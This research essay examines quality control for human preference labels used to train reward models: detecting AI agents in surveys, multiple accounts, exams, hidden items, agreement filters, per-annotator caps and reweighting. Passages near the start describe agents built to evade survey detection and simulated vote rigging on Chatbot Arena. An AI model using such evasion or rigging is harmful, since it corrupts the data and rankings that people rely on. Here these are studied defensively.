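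If annotators behave the same way, those asked to choose between two answers and briefly justify the choice may choose at random and still submit a fluent justification. The organiser could then learn little from the justification about whether the annotator had read the answers.

Written justifications are still worth collecting alongside clicks, because they help detect AI agents. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each and compared the results with those of 3,242 people. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' written answers differed from people's far more than their timing, clicks or self-ratings did.

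One reason to expect few agents has been their cost. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. The tests never detected it, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run per survey, while participants earned $1. Preference annotation can pay much better. At the $28 to $90 an hour in Meta's campaign, the 8.2 minutes that people needed for the survey would be worth $3.83 to $12.30. At the upper end, running even this expensive agent would be profitable. The agents that Rilla and colleagues tested cost at most $1.81 per survey, and the fully open ones cost only the electricity, though their makers had not tuned them to evade detection.

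### Several accounts and organised votes

Someone with several accounts can get around a limit on labels per account and may supply both labels for a double-annotated item. In Xu and Malkin's study, 40.8% of MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. The researchers read this as a possible sign of coordination, but it isn't proof, because several honest people may use one network.

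Researchers can also easily mistake poor human responses for automated ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a 2022 paper attributed 97% of the responses in its sample to bots, and later papers replied that most poor-quality responses come from humans. Gordon's team found that differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than agents or help from chatbots.

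Public voting sites also give companies a reason to manipulate votes, because a high ranking for their model is valuable. Two studies from January 2025 simulated such manipulation of Chatbot Arena offline. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* reports that hundreds were enough, even with about 1.7 million real votes on record. Models close together in a ranking have nearly equal scores, so a small number of votes can swap their places.

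The site's operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempt at manipulation. They already limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and they were adding a login and another test for bots. The simulations therefore show a weakness in an earlier version of the site.

Agreement checks help little on such a site. Visitors bring their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same pair of answers, and the operators can only look for odd patterns across a user's votes. A campaign that assigns items to annotators is harder to manipulate, because a dishonest annotator can't choose which items to label.

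### Entry tests

Pools of supposed experts still need checks. Futurism, citing *Inc.*, describes a programme in which Scale AI was to supply experts to train Google's models. According to internal documents, contributors submitted large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and text from ChatGPT, and many still got paid. In a statement quoted by ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since spam may enter a project without reaching customers.

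A strict exam is the most direct way to keep careless people out. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, needed people to spot images that mixed two meanings of a word, such as a "bark" that suggests both a tree and a dog. Of the 7,765 people who began the training, 6,477 got at least three of five practice tasks right and went on to the exam. There, 5,297 finished all 21 tasks, and 1,138 passed by getting at least 18 right. (The paper also counts 1,436 annotators in the main task, without explaining the difference.)

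So 15% of those who started training passed. The finishers completed more than 111,000 exam tasks, about one for every four labels in the main job. This was practical because an image took 3.8 seconds on average. If a comparison of two long answers took five minutes, an exam with the same number of tasks and the same difficulty would take about eight hours of candidates' time for every annotator admitted.

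Requiring 18 correct answers out of 21 on this exam, rather than 16, mainly excludes people who are trying but make mistakes, because few guessers would pass at either mark. With two possible answers per question, a guesser has a 1.3% chance of getting at least 16 right and a 0.07% chance of getting at least 18. Someone who answers four questions in five correctly would pass 77% of the time with a pass mark of 16, but only 37% of the time with a pass mark of 18.

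Any test formally makes a pool screened, but the pool is still effectively open unless the test turns away many people who read the instructions. Nearly 80% of those who finished Kaskov's exam failed it, and it is hard to believe they were all guessing, so by this standard the pool was clearly screened. The paper praises crowdsourcing for its varied annotators, but that benefit depends on the people who passed being as varied as those who applied.

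The loss may be worth it for an objective task, but it is harder to justify in a preference campaign, especially if the exam includes questions about taste.

### Hidden items and timing

Entry tests measure only how people behave while they know they are taking a test. Organisers can keep checking afterwards by mixing hidden items with known answers into the ordinary tasks. In Kaskov and colleagues' campaign, each new task had a 10% chance of being a hidden item, and annotators who answered one incorrectly were blocked. Annotators completed 57,822 hidden items and 438,667 ordinary tasks, so nearly 12% of their work produced no new data. The campaign disqualified 455 people based on the hidden items.

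This method finds random clickers quickly. Only 3% of them would get five hidden items right if each item had two possible answers. But blocking people for a single mistake is hard on those who work a lot. Kaskov's annotators saw about 40 hidden items each on average, and an annotator who is right 98% of the time has a 55% chance of making at least one error in 40. A minimum success rate would be fairer. Kaskov's team did pay the people it blocked.

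Hidden items need an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute, which makes them easy for a language model. The same is true of most attention checks, so neither method is very effective against automated labeling.

Timing checks have a similar limit. Kaskov and colleagues blocked people for 14 days or more if they labelled an image in under a second, which is too fast to have looked at it. But people using chatbots may not be fast. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

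Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copy and paste on MTurk. Suspected use of language models fell to at least 27.5%, though some participants apparently got around the block. But 29.4% of responses were now low quality, for example a bare "yes" to an open question, so the block didn't stop careless answers. On Prolific, they asked one group not to use AI and found no suspected cases among 50 people, compared with four in the group they didn't ask. These numbers are too small to show that the request worked, but making it takes almost no effort.

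### Identity checks and discarded work

Verifying account holders' identities is the most direct defence against multiple accounts, and Rilla and colleagues also recommend it against agents. It also lets platforms compare a person's new behaviour with their history. However, a verified person can still ask a chatbot for the answers. Prolific advertises its participants as ID-checked, yet 45% of participants in the pilot on Prolific copied or pasted.

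Identity checks exclude people who lack suitable documents or don't want to share them, and a login will put off some casual visitors to a voting site. Organisers also have to protect the information they collect about annotators. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes public documents that listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "cheating". Other entries named people whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned".

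Some organisers skip these precautions and discard bad work afterwards, which can be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", researchers paid 41 crowdworkers and had to discard the work of 23. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students. Gordon's team also found, on a larger scale, that platforms with their own panels charged more but were the cheapest once poor responses had been removed.

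### Filtering by agreement

Organisers can also remove annotators who often disagree with the rest, or items on which annotators disagree. Both methods are easy to apply because they need no hidden items or personal data, but they can also delete honest opinions.

Suppose 80% of the annotators in a pool share one taste and the other 20% share a different one. On contested items, everyone in the majority picks A and everyone in the minority picks B. On all other items, any two careful people agree 90% of the time. If 40% of items are contested, a member of the majority will agree with a randomly chosen annotator 86% of the time, and a member of the minority 62% of the time. Someone who clicks at random will agree 50% of the time. Removing everyone whose agreement rate is below 65% would therefore remove the whole minority as well as the random clickers.

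If 70% of items are contested, the minority's agreement falls to 41%, below the clickers', so no agreement cutoff can remove the clickers without also removing the minority.

The filter can distort the results more than the careless labels it was meant to remove. With the minority gone, a true preference of 80% appears as 100%, whereas leaving in one random label in five would have made it appear as 74%. Real campaigns resemble this example to the extent that their items divide people by taste. In at least one campaign, dropping low-agreement labelers did not help.

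Filtering items by agreement has a similar effect. Kaskov and colleagues began with three labels per image and accepted the result only if all three matched. Otherwise they added labels, up to nine, and relaxed the threshold slightly at the end. 9,496 of 104,450 images still stayed unlabelled because they never reached the required agreement. Requiring agreement is defensible when the question is what a picture shows. But if a preference campaign kept only items with three matching labels, items on which 80% of people prefer A would survive about half the time, and 98% of those kept would favour A. The dataset would then show near-unanimous preference for A on these items, even though one person in five disagrees.

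A safer filter uses evidence unrelated to taste, such as people's answers to hidden items or their consistency when they see the same item twice. Organisers can also check whether the annotators they are about to remove agree with one another, as people who share a minority taste do and careless clickers don't. Automated accounts and multiple accounts run by one person also agree, so organisers would still need account records, such as payment details or shared internet addresses, to tell these apart from a real minority.

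## Limits on how many items one annotator labels

Some annotators label far more items than others, so a dataset can reflect the taste of a few people even if the organisers remove every careless or automated label. They can prevent this by capping how many items each person labels.

A total cap limits how many labels one annotator can give over the whole campaign. In a campaign of 20,000 labels, a cap of 200 limits each annotator to 1% of the total.

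A daily cap, such as the ELOQUENT campaign's limit of 30 tasks per annotator, prevents very long sessions and gives the organiser time to notice a careless or automated account before it submits many bad labels. But it doesn't stop one person from supplying a large share of the labels in a long campaign, since someone who does 30 tasks every day for three months completes about 2,700.

A percentage cap limits a person's share directly. Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, allowed no MTurk worker to label more than 20% of the tweets in a task, to prevent any individual from having undue influence on the result. Two workers labelled each tweet, so one person could supply at most 10% of the labels, and each task needed at least ten workers. A percentage cap only works if the organiser can predict the campaign's size. If the campaign ends early, someone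 who has already reached the limit will have labelled a larger share than planned.

A cap on the whole campaign may still let one annotator supply most of the labels in a small part of it. In the example with 20,000 labels, if only 300 are for Italian prompts, one person could supply two-thirds of them without exceeding the limit of 200. Alizadeh and colleagues avoided this by applying their cap to each task separately. Any cap also depends on each person having only one account.

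### The argument for a cap

The argument depends on four claims:

- annotators have personal leanings that persist from one item to the next;
- without a cap, a few people supply most of the labels;
- a model trained on the labels learns those people's leanings;
- a cap spreads the labels over more people at an acceptable cost.

The benefit of a cap depends on how much annotators' leanings differ and how unevenly they share the work. If leanings changed at random from item to item, they would average out like other noise, no matter who did the labelling. A cap would also change nothing if everyone labelled about the same amount anyway.

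### The effective number of annotators

Suppose an organiser wants to estimate how often people choose the longer of two answers. Annotators choose it at an average rate μ, but annotator a has a lasting leaning b_a above or below that average, and every single label also contains some random error. If annotator a supplies a share s_a of all labels, the average label is

μ + Σ s_a b_a + (average error)

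If the leanings have variance σ_a², the errors have variance σ_e², and all of them are independent, the variance of this average is

σ_a² Σ s_a² + σ_e² / (N × K)

Here σ_a² measures how much annotators differ, and N × K is the total number of labels. The formula leaves out differences between items, which would add another term. Collecting more labels reduces the error term, but not the annotator term if the same people supply the extra labels in the same proportions.

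With A annotators who all label equally many items, Σ s_a² is A × (1/A)² = 1/A, so the annotator term is σ_a² / A. When shares are unequal, the effective number of annotators is the number of equally productive people who would give the same variance:

n_eff = 1 / Σ s_a²

A cap on each annotator's share guarantees a minimum effective number of annotators. If no annotator's share exceeds m, then Σ s_a² is at most m × Σ s_a, which equals m because the shares add up to 1. The effective number is therefore at least 1/m, so a cap of 1% guarantees at least 100 effective annotators.

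Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a campaign that shows how far the effective number can fall below the head count. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. It hired 10 contractors through Upwork and another 46 through the data-labelling company Surge AI, and the five most active supplied about half the data. If those five had equal shares, each supplied 10%. The other 51 supplied a little under 1% each, so

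Σ s_a² = 5 × 0.10² + 51 × (0.50 / 51)² = 0.055

and the effective number is about 18. This is an upper limit, because unequal shares within either group would lower it. If one of the five had supplied 30% of the data and the other four 5% each, the figure would be between 9 and 10.

The top five contractors' half of the data includes both comparisons and demonstrations, in which contractors searched for information and wrote answers themselves. The campaign produced 21,548 comparisons, which took about 10 minutes each, and 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15. If the top five did the two tasks in the same proportion as everyone else, they averaged nearly 2,800 tasks and more than 500 hours of work each.

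How much this matters depends on σ_a. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer half the time on average, but their personal rates have a standard deviation σ_a of 10 percentage points. Then σ_a² is 0.01 and σ_e² is about 0.24. With 20,000 labels and 18 effective annotators, the standard error of the average is 2.4 points. Doubling the number of labels from the same people barely changes it, while raising the effective number of annotators to 100 lowers it to 1.1 points. If σ_a is only 2 points, going from 18 to 100 effective annotators reduces the standard error from 0.6 to 0.4 points, which few organisers would pay much for.

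Some theoretical work assumes that the annotator for each comparison is drawn at random, with everyone equally likely to be chosen. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for example, uses this model. The assumption doesn't hold in a campaign where five people do half the work.

### Whether annotators have lasting leanings

The clearest evidence of lasting leanings comes from work on offensive language. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) analysed Wikipedia comments, each labelled as toxic or not by about ten people. On comments labelled by both groups, native speakers of English called 16.9% toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. Women called 16.4% toxic and men 12.1%. People over 30 were also more likely than younger people to call a comment toxic. The same patterns appeared in two related datasets about personal attacks and aggression. Momentary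 moods or slips can't easily explain such consistent differences between groups.

The team also estimated how often each annotator missed toxic comments or flagged harmless ones. Age, gender and native language were related to these rates in most of the tests, while education was not. The team treated the majority's label as correct, so someone with a minority view counts as biased even if the view is reasonable. That doesn't matter much for a cap, which depends only on whether people differ consistently.

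These results capture only the differences associated with measured traits, so individuals may differ more than the group averages do. Annotators may also differ more or less in their preferences between two answers than in their judgements of toxicity. An organiser can estimate σ_a in a pilot by giving annotators randomly assigned items and checking whether their rates differ more than chance would explain.

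### Whether models learn who wrote the data

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether models learn annotators' habits, using three datasets of text written by crowdworkers. In OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts. In CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions about everyday knowledge. In MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A few people had written much of the text, particularly in the two question sets. The effective numbers in the table are upper limits calculated from the published shares.

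| | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 11,096 | 5,457 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 132 | 84 | 380 |
| Share written by the top five | 70% | 53% | 22% |
| Effective number of annotators, at most | 10 | 12 | 67 |
| Accuracy without annotator identity | 53.6% | 52.2% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with annotator identity | 55.3% | 56.4% | 84.5% |

The researchers first trained BERT, a language model from 2018, with and without a code in each example identifying who wrote it. Adding the code raised accuracy on all three datasets, with the largest gain on OpenBookQA. The gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

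They then trained the model to identify from the text alone which of the five most prolific writers had written an example, or whether someone else had. They measured success with the F score, which combines the share of identifications that were correct with the share of a writer's examples that the model found. A perfect score is 1. On CommonsenseQA, the scores for the five writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On OpenBookQA, the score for the person who had written 24% of the dataset was 0.8. On MNLI, all the scores were below 0.5.

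In a third experiment, the team kept all the examples by certain writers out of the training data, tested the model on them, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five occasional writers, and accuracy fell in every group, by 12 to 23 points. The largest drop came from a test set of only about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but the fact that accuracy fell in all five groups is more convincing. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

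A model trained without the examples by OpenBookQA's most prolific writer did about as well on that person's questions as on a random sample. When other writers were held out, accuracy was lower for some and higher for others. But some people write easier questions, which could hide the effect of the model not having seen a writer's habits in training.

To test whether the held-out writer's examples were hard or just unfamiliar to the model, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of them back into the training data and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions had only been hard, a few extra examples shouldn't have made much difference. Accuracy rose quickly on the two question sets, by 10 to 20 points, but hardly changed on MNLI. The researchers suggest that MNLI was more robust because of its size and because the work was spread more evenly among its writers, but the experiments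 don't show which mattered more.

### From writing text to choosing answers

Geva's annotators wrote text, whereas preference annotators mostly choose between texts that models have written. When annotators write examples, their habits of phrasing appear in the text, and a model can learn how those habits relate to the correct answer. Choosing between existing texts doesn't add the annotator's phrasing to them. Applying Geva's results to preference labels is therefore an inference, and the size of the effect may be very different.

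The inference is stronger when annotators write their own prompts, because a reward model could in principle learn to recognise a worker's style of prompt and then predict that worker's preferences. In Anthropic's early campaign, the roughly 20 workers who produced 80% of the data wrote both the prompts and the labels.

Even if a reward model can't identify individual annotators, it still fits the mixture of labels it receives, so it can learn one annotator's preference for longer answers from length alone. In the earlier length example, one label in five went to the longer answer regardless of quality, which put two equally good answers 0.41 apart in reward. If all those labels came from one annotator, capping that person's share at 10% of the labels would reduce the difference to 0.20, and capping it at 1% would reduce it to 0.02.

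The InstructGPT team tested this more directly by leaving some labelers out of the training data. Its reward models were nearly three percentage points less accurate on those labelers than on the others. This suggests that reward models do learn something specific to their annotators, but the loss was much smaller than on OpenBookQA. Any organiser who records which annotator gave each label can repeat the test.

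### Caps in practice

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited annotators on Prolific and let each take part up to 200 times. If one participation produced one annotation, someone who reached the limit would have supplied about 4.5% of the 4,440 annotations in the first experiment. They also let each person do only one type of annotation, such as checking answers for errors or rating their overall quality. They did this because when people rated answers while also checking them for errors, their ratings followed those errors more closely than the ratings of people who only judged quality.

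In *Crowdsourcing for Beyond Polarity Sentiment Analysis*, Haralabopoulos and Simperl (2017) built a dictionary of words and the emotions they evoke. They wanted at least 100 contributors, so they capped each person at 660 annotations, not counting test questions. More than 180 people took part, with a mean of 429 annotations and a median of 580, so the cap restricted many of them. As there were more than 70,000 annotations outside the test questions, the cap ensured an effective number of contributors above 100.

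The cap limited each person's influence but not how many similar people joined, so the data was still unbalanced. Workers from India and Venezuela did 92% of the task and labelled more than 30% of the word groups "joy", while workers from several other countries used a wider range of emotions. Some of the "joy" labels were probably careless, since one worker chose "joy" for 99% of the test words. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer too often, which left only about 22,000 annotations from 95 people.

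*Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025), an Icelandic project, reports no cap and had a much more uneven distribution. Its 170 volunteers labeled blog comments for toxicity, emotions and other traits. They gave an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5, so the less active half must have supplied no more than about 12% of the labels. The effective number of annotators was at most 108, and it could have been far lower if a few volunteers did most of the remaining work.

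With a limit of 100 labels per person, the project would have lost at least 44% of its data unless the less active volunteers had labeled more or new ones had joined. It offered no pay, only a prize for one participant chosen at random, so it had no simple way to buy the missing labels.

Work was spread more evenly in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which had thousands of annotators. The median annotator had 26 conversations and the most active had 249. When work is spread this evenly, a stricter cap can do little for the dataset as a whole.

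### Practice and fatigue

One objection to caps is that they force people to leave just as they are getting good at the work. In *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su (2014) paid MTurk workers to highlight diseases in abstracts of medical papers and compared the results with expert annotations. The average F score was 0.764 for all 145 workers, 0.767 for those who had completed more than ten abstracts, and 0.791 for those with at least a hundred.

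This difference is small, and practice may not explain it. People who were good at the task from the start may have stayed longer. The most active workers also received more feedback, because the system compared their work with the expert annotations on one abstract in ten. Comparing each person's early and late work would show whether people improved. Many items in preference annotation have no expert answer, so it's less clear what improvement would mean there. An annotator may become better at finding errors, or just more used to the organiser's style.

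Fatigue is a reason to limit how many items one annotator labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the things that affect human judgements. It also warns of annotator drift, a gradual change in how people label, and recommends regular audits and calibration tasks, which check whether annotators still apply the same standards.

These projects offer little evidence that tiredness makes preference labels worse. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues found that volunteers did less of the tasks that came later in the list, and suggested fatigue or different priorities as possible causes, but this doesn't show that the labels themselves got worse. In surveys of the WebGPT contractors, a significant minority said the work was repetitive, although the vast majority enjoyed it. OpenAI surveyed only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so those who found the work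 unbearable may have left before the survey.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) also suggest, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, that prolonged stress or distressing content could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. For example, strained annotators might start to favour answers that offer strong emotional validation. If most of the pool worked under the same conditions, the shift would remain in the data no matter how many people took part.

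This is presented as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, not as a finding. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not preference ranking, and the datasets rarely record workload, breaks or time on task. An organiser could start by recording these details and assigning items at random, then compare labels from the beginning and end of long sessions.

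The arguments about practice and fatigue can both be right, because they concern different caps. An organiser who believes that annotators improve with practice can set a high total cap, or none, and still use a daily cap to prevent exhausting sessions.

### The cost of recruiting more people

Every new annotator costs money before supplying a useful label. In the PubMed study, workers earned $0.30 for a survey and four training abstracts, then $0.06 for each further abstract. The average cost per further abstract was therefore $0.12 for a worker who completed five and $0.063 for one who completed a hundred.

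The project cost $573.60, including $43.50 for training. A cap of 20 abstracts per worker would have required at least 442 workers instead of 145, and training the extra workers would have raised the total to about $663. Recruitment would probably have been the bigger obstacle. Of the 346 people who took the entry test, 145 passed and did at least one abstract. At that rate, more than a thousand people would have had to take the test.

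The costs can be higher when training takes longer. The WebGPT team gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and, to measure agreement, prepared about 100 comparisons for every annotator to complete. At 10 minutes each, those comparisons took about 17 hours per person.

If the team had capped each contractor at 500 tasks, the five busiest would have done far less, and replacing their lost work at the average pace of the others would have required about 42 more people. If each new person needed 20 hours for the trial and the shared comparisons, that would have added 840 hours, or 16%, to a campaign of roughly 5,100 hours. The effective number of annotators would have risen from 18 to about 95. Whether that is worth the extra hours depends on how much the annotators' leanings differ. If they vary by 10 points, the cap would more than halve the standard error in the earlier example, but if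 they vary by 2 points, the team could better spend the money on something else.

Halving the cap doubles the guaranteed effective number of annotators, but it reduces the standard deviation due to personal leanings by only about 30%. It can also double the fixed cost of training annotators.

### Leanings that the whole pool shares

A cap cannot remove a leaning that everyone in the pool shares. If the pool's average differs from that of the target population by an amount d, the expected squared error becomes

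d² + σ_a² Σ s_a² + σ_e² / (N × K)

Suppose annotators choose longer answers 5 percentage points more often than the intended users do. In the earlier example with large personal leanings, raising the effective number of annotators from 18 to 100 would reduce the typical error only from 5.5 points to 5.1.

Hosking and colleagues found a bias of this kind despite their cap. They instructed models to answer in either an assertive or a cautious tone and asked annotators to mark factual errors. They also checked about 60 answers of each kind themselves. Excluding refusals, they found errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers, where annotators had marked only 2.2%, and in 12.5% of the cautious answers, where annotators had marked 7.1%. The samples are small and the researchers weren't neutral judges, but the gap for assertive answers is large. Annotators as a group seem to have trusted confident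 answers too much, and a stricter cap would not have changed that.

Some leanings that annotators share are weak. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, human annotators had a slight tendency to favour longer answers when the difference in length was moderate, and shorter ones when it was very large.

A cap on items per annotator does not reduce leanings that annotators share. Organisers can reduce these by recruiting different people or by changing the instructions, for example to require fact-checking. They can also correct the model afterwards. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in reward models to their training data and tests further training on counterfactual examples built to counter those biases. This produced modest gains, reducing the average calibration error by 6.9% and another measure of bias by 10.6%.

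Capping how many items each person labels may also lead to more contradictory labels if it brings in annotators with different tastes. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text formatting. The experiments didn't test caps, but this risk is a reason to prefer a small, well-trained group when annotators stand in for the designers. It is not a reason to do so when the campaign is meant to record what a population prefers.

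### Reweighting the labels

An organiser can let prolific annotators continue but count each of their labels less. When training a reward model, this means multiplying the loss for each label by a weight. The organiser can choose the weights so that they add up to the same total for every annotator.

In a campaign with 20,000 labels and WebGPT's distribution of work, five people would supply 2,000 labels each and 51 people about 196 each. If personal leanings vary by 10 points, the standard error is 2.4 points without weights and 1.4 points when every person has equal weight. Equal weighting increases the error term because the many labels from prolific annotators count for less, but the reduction in the annotator term far outweighs this increase.

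Equal weights become risky when some people have labelled very little, because a careless person with three labels would then have as much influence as a careful one with 2,000. A better rule is to make a person's total weight proportional to

1 / (σ_a² + σ_e² / n_a)

where n_a is the number of labels from that person. With the same values as before, someone with 24 labels receives half as much weight as someone with an unlimited number. The rule needs an estimate of σ_a, and it assumes that prolific and occasional annotators are equally careful.

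Reweighting preserves every label and costs almost nothing, but it can't raise the effective number of annotators above the actual number, which was 56 in OpenAI's campaign. A cap would have forced the team to recruit more people. Reweighting can also change the mix of topics. If the busiest annotators labelled most of the programming questions, those questions will count for less unless the organiser corrects for that too.

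### Modelling annotators' leanings

A more ambitious method is to estimate each annotator's leaning and remove it. For example, the organiser could add a term to a Bradley–Terry model for how strongly each annotator favours longer answers, then set that term to the pool's average when using the reward model.

Estimating how often one annotator chooses the longer answer requires many labels. With 50 labelled pairs, the standard error of that rate is about 7 percentage points, so a real leaning of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 500 pairs, it is about 2 points. A low cap limits the damage an unusual annotator can do, but it also makes that person harder to identify.

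Liu and colleagues deal with this by using group membership as a starting point. Their method, GroupAnno, estimates how often each annotator correctly flags toxic comments and how often they correctly pass harmless ones. It models each rate as an overall average plus adjustments for age, gender, language and education, with room for individual differences. The estimate for someone with few labels therefore stays close to the group's, while the estimate for someone with many labels can differ more.

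The calculation begins with the majority's label for each comment. It then estimates the annotators' rates, uses them to work out which labels are probably correct, and repeats the two steps. According to the team, this recovers the true labels more accurately than competing methods. The method assumes that every comment has a true label, but many preference items have none. It also requires demographic data. An organiser who treats a group's view as a bias to remove may erase a difference the campaign was meant to record.

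### Testing on separate annotators

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people produce the training and test sets. If the same annotators produce both, a model can score well by learning their habits, and the organiser won't notice that it does worse on other people's data. Using separate annotators shows how much the model depends on the people who produced its training set, but doesn't reduce that dependence.

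Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors for one of their main evaluations, which compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. These contractors had never seen the detailed training instructions, and they preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. The team was mainly concerned that its own criteria might not match those of ordinary users, and new annotators with minimal instructions are a reasonable check on that.

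The test pool also needs enough people. For the benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students in computer science labelled every item, and the final set contains 3,725 items. A cap could not have made the workload more even, but the effective number of annotators is still only three. A model's score on this benchmark therefore partly measures how well it matches the preferences of three people with similar training.

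Test annotators recruited through the same channel as the training annotators can reveal that a model has learned the habits of a few prolific individuals. But people from the same platform may all trust confident answers or favour the same style. To detect such shared preferences, the organiser has to recruit at least some of the test annotators elsewhere.

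## What a second label on the same item shows

In double annotation, two annotators label the same item independently, so the organiser can see whether they choose the same answer, which a single label can't show. Over many items, the two sets of labels give an agreement rate, and the items on which the labels differ are candidates for a closer look.

A second label isn't enough to correct an error by majority vote. If one annotator picks A by mistake and the other picks B, each option gets one vote, and the labels don't show which annotator was wrong.

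### Other ways to check a label

Organisers use several other procedures that produce more than one judgement per item, and a mismatch means something different in each.

| Procedure | Who gives the further label | What a mismatch can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Double annotation | Another annotator, who doesn't see the first label | A slip, an unclear instruction or a difference in taste |
| Repeated item | The same annotator, some time later | A slip or an unstable preference |
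| Review | Someone who sees the first label | An error that the reviewer noticed and chose to correct |
| Shared subset | Every annotator, on the same few items | Who differs from the rest, and how divided the pool is on each item |

Review produces misleadingly high agreement if reviewers approve labels without reading the answers. Suppose two independent annotators would agree 72% of the time, and a reviewer approves half the labels unread and judges the rest independently. Agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 86%, but the labels are no more accurate. A careful reviewer may still do better than an independent second annotator, for example by following up on a fact the first annotator checked.

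A shared subset gives a lot of information about a few items. If 20 annotators all label the same 100 items, the organiser can easily tell an item that splits the pool evenly from one that splits it 90 to 10. The same 2,000 labels would be enough to label 1,000 items twice. That covers more of the dataset but gives little information about any one item, since two labels match half the time even when the pool is evenly split.

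An organiser can also collect one label on every item and a second on a small random subset. With 100 double-labelled items and an agreement rate near 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, which is small enough for a rough check but too large for comparing two vendors. The subset should have the same mix of models, topics and languages as the full dataset, because agreement falls when the two answers are close in quality.

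### OpenAI's summarisation campaign

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an OpenAI campaign that preceded InstructGPT. Labelers read two summaries of a Reddit post, chose the better one and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons. Most had only one label, because the team wanted to cover as many comparisons as possible, but about 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a pool shared among labelers. The team used the agreement rates as a crude measure of quality and showed labelers cases of disagreement to help them improve.

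In the training data, labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. A single labeler also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. Where enough labelers had labeled the same comparison, the team took the majority choice of three, which agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

The researchers did not agree with one another much more often. On comparisons between summaries from one small model, two researchers agreed 73% of the time (±4 points), while labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2). The difference could be due to chance. The team had also trained labelers on its own choices and dismissed the weakest performers, which partly explains the labelers' high agreement with the researchers.

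Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. These figures don't show whether discussion helped people notice their own mistakes or led them to give way to a persuasive colleague.

### A model with independent errors

A simple model fits these figures well. Suppose that every item has a correct answer, that each labeler finds it with the same probability p, and that labelers err independently. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

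agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.72 and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.72 − 1)) / 2 = 0.83

The majority of three labelers is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

If the researchers are also right 83% of the time, the majority should agree with them on 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78% of items, close to the observed 77%. In this model, accuracy rises by 9 points but agreement with the researchers rises by only 6, because the researchers also make errors. Even a labeler who was always right would agree with them only 83% of the time.

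In the model, both labelers are right on 69% of items, both are wrong on 3%, and they differ on the other 28%. When they agree, they are right 96% of the time. When they differ, each is equally likely to be right, so an organiser who picks one of the two labels at random gets 69% + 14% = 83% of items right, the same as with a single label.

### Where the model breaks down

The fit would be just as good if the disagreements reflected differing preferences rather than errors. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every item 83% of people prefer one answer and 17% prefer the other. Two people drawn at random will agree 72% of the time. The majority of three will pick the more popular answer 92% of the time and agree with a further random person 78% of the time. These predictions are the same as before, but "accuracy" now means preferring the more popular answer.

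Shared biases are harder to detect. Suppose one item in five contains a trap, such as the confidently worded errors that Hosking's annotators mostly missed, and labelers are wrong on 83% of these items but right on 83% of the others. Labelers still agree with one another 72% of the time. If the researchers are misled by the same traps, the majority of three still agrees with them 78% of the time. But the majority is right on only 75% of items, compared with 92% without the traps, and on the trapped items it is wrong more often than a single labeler.

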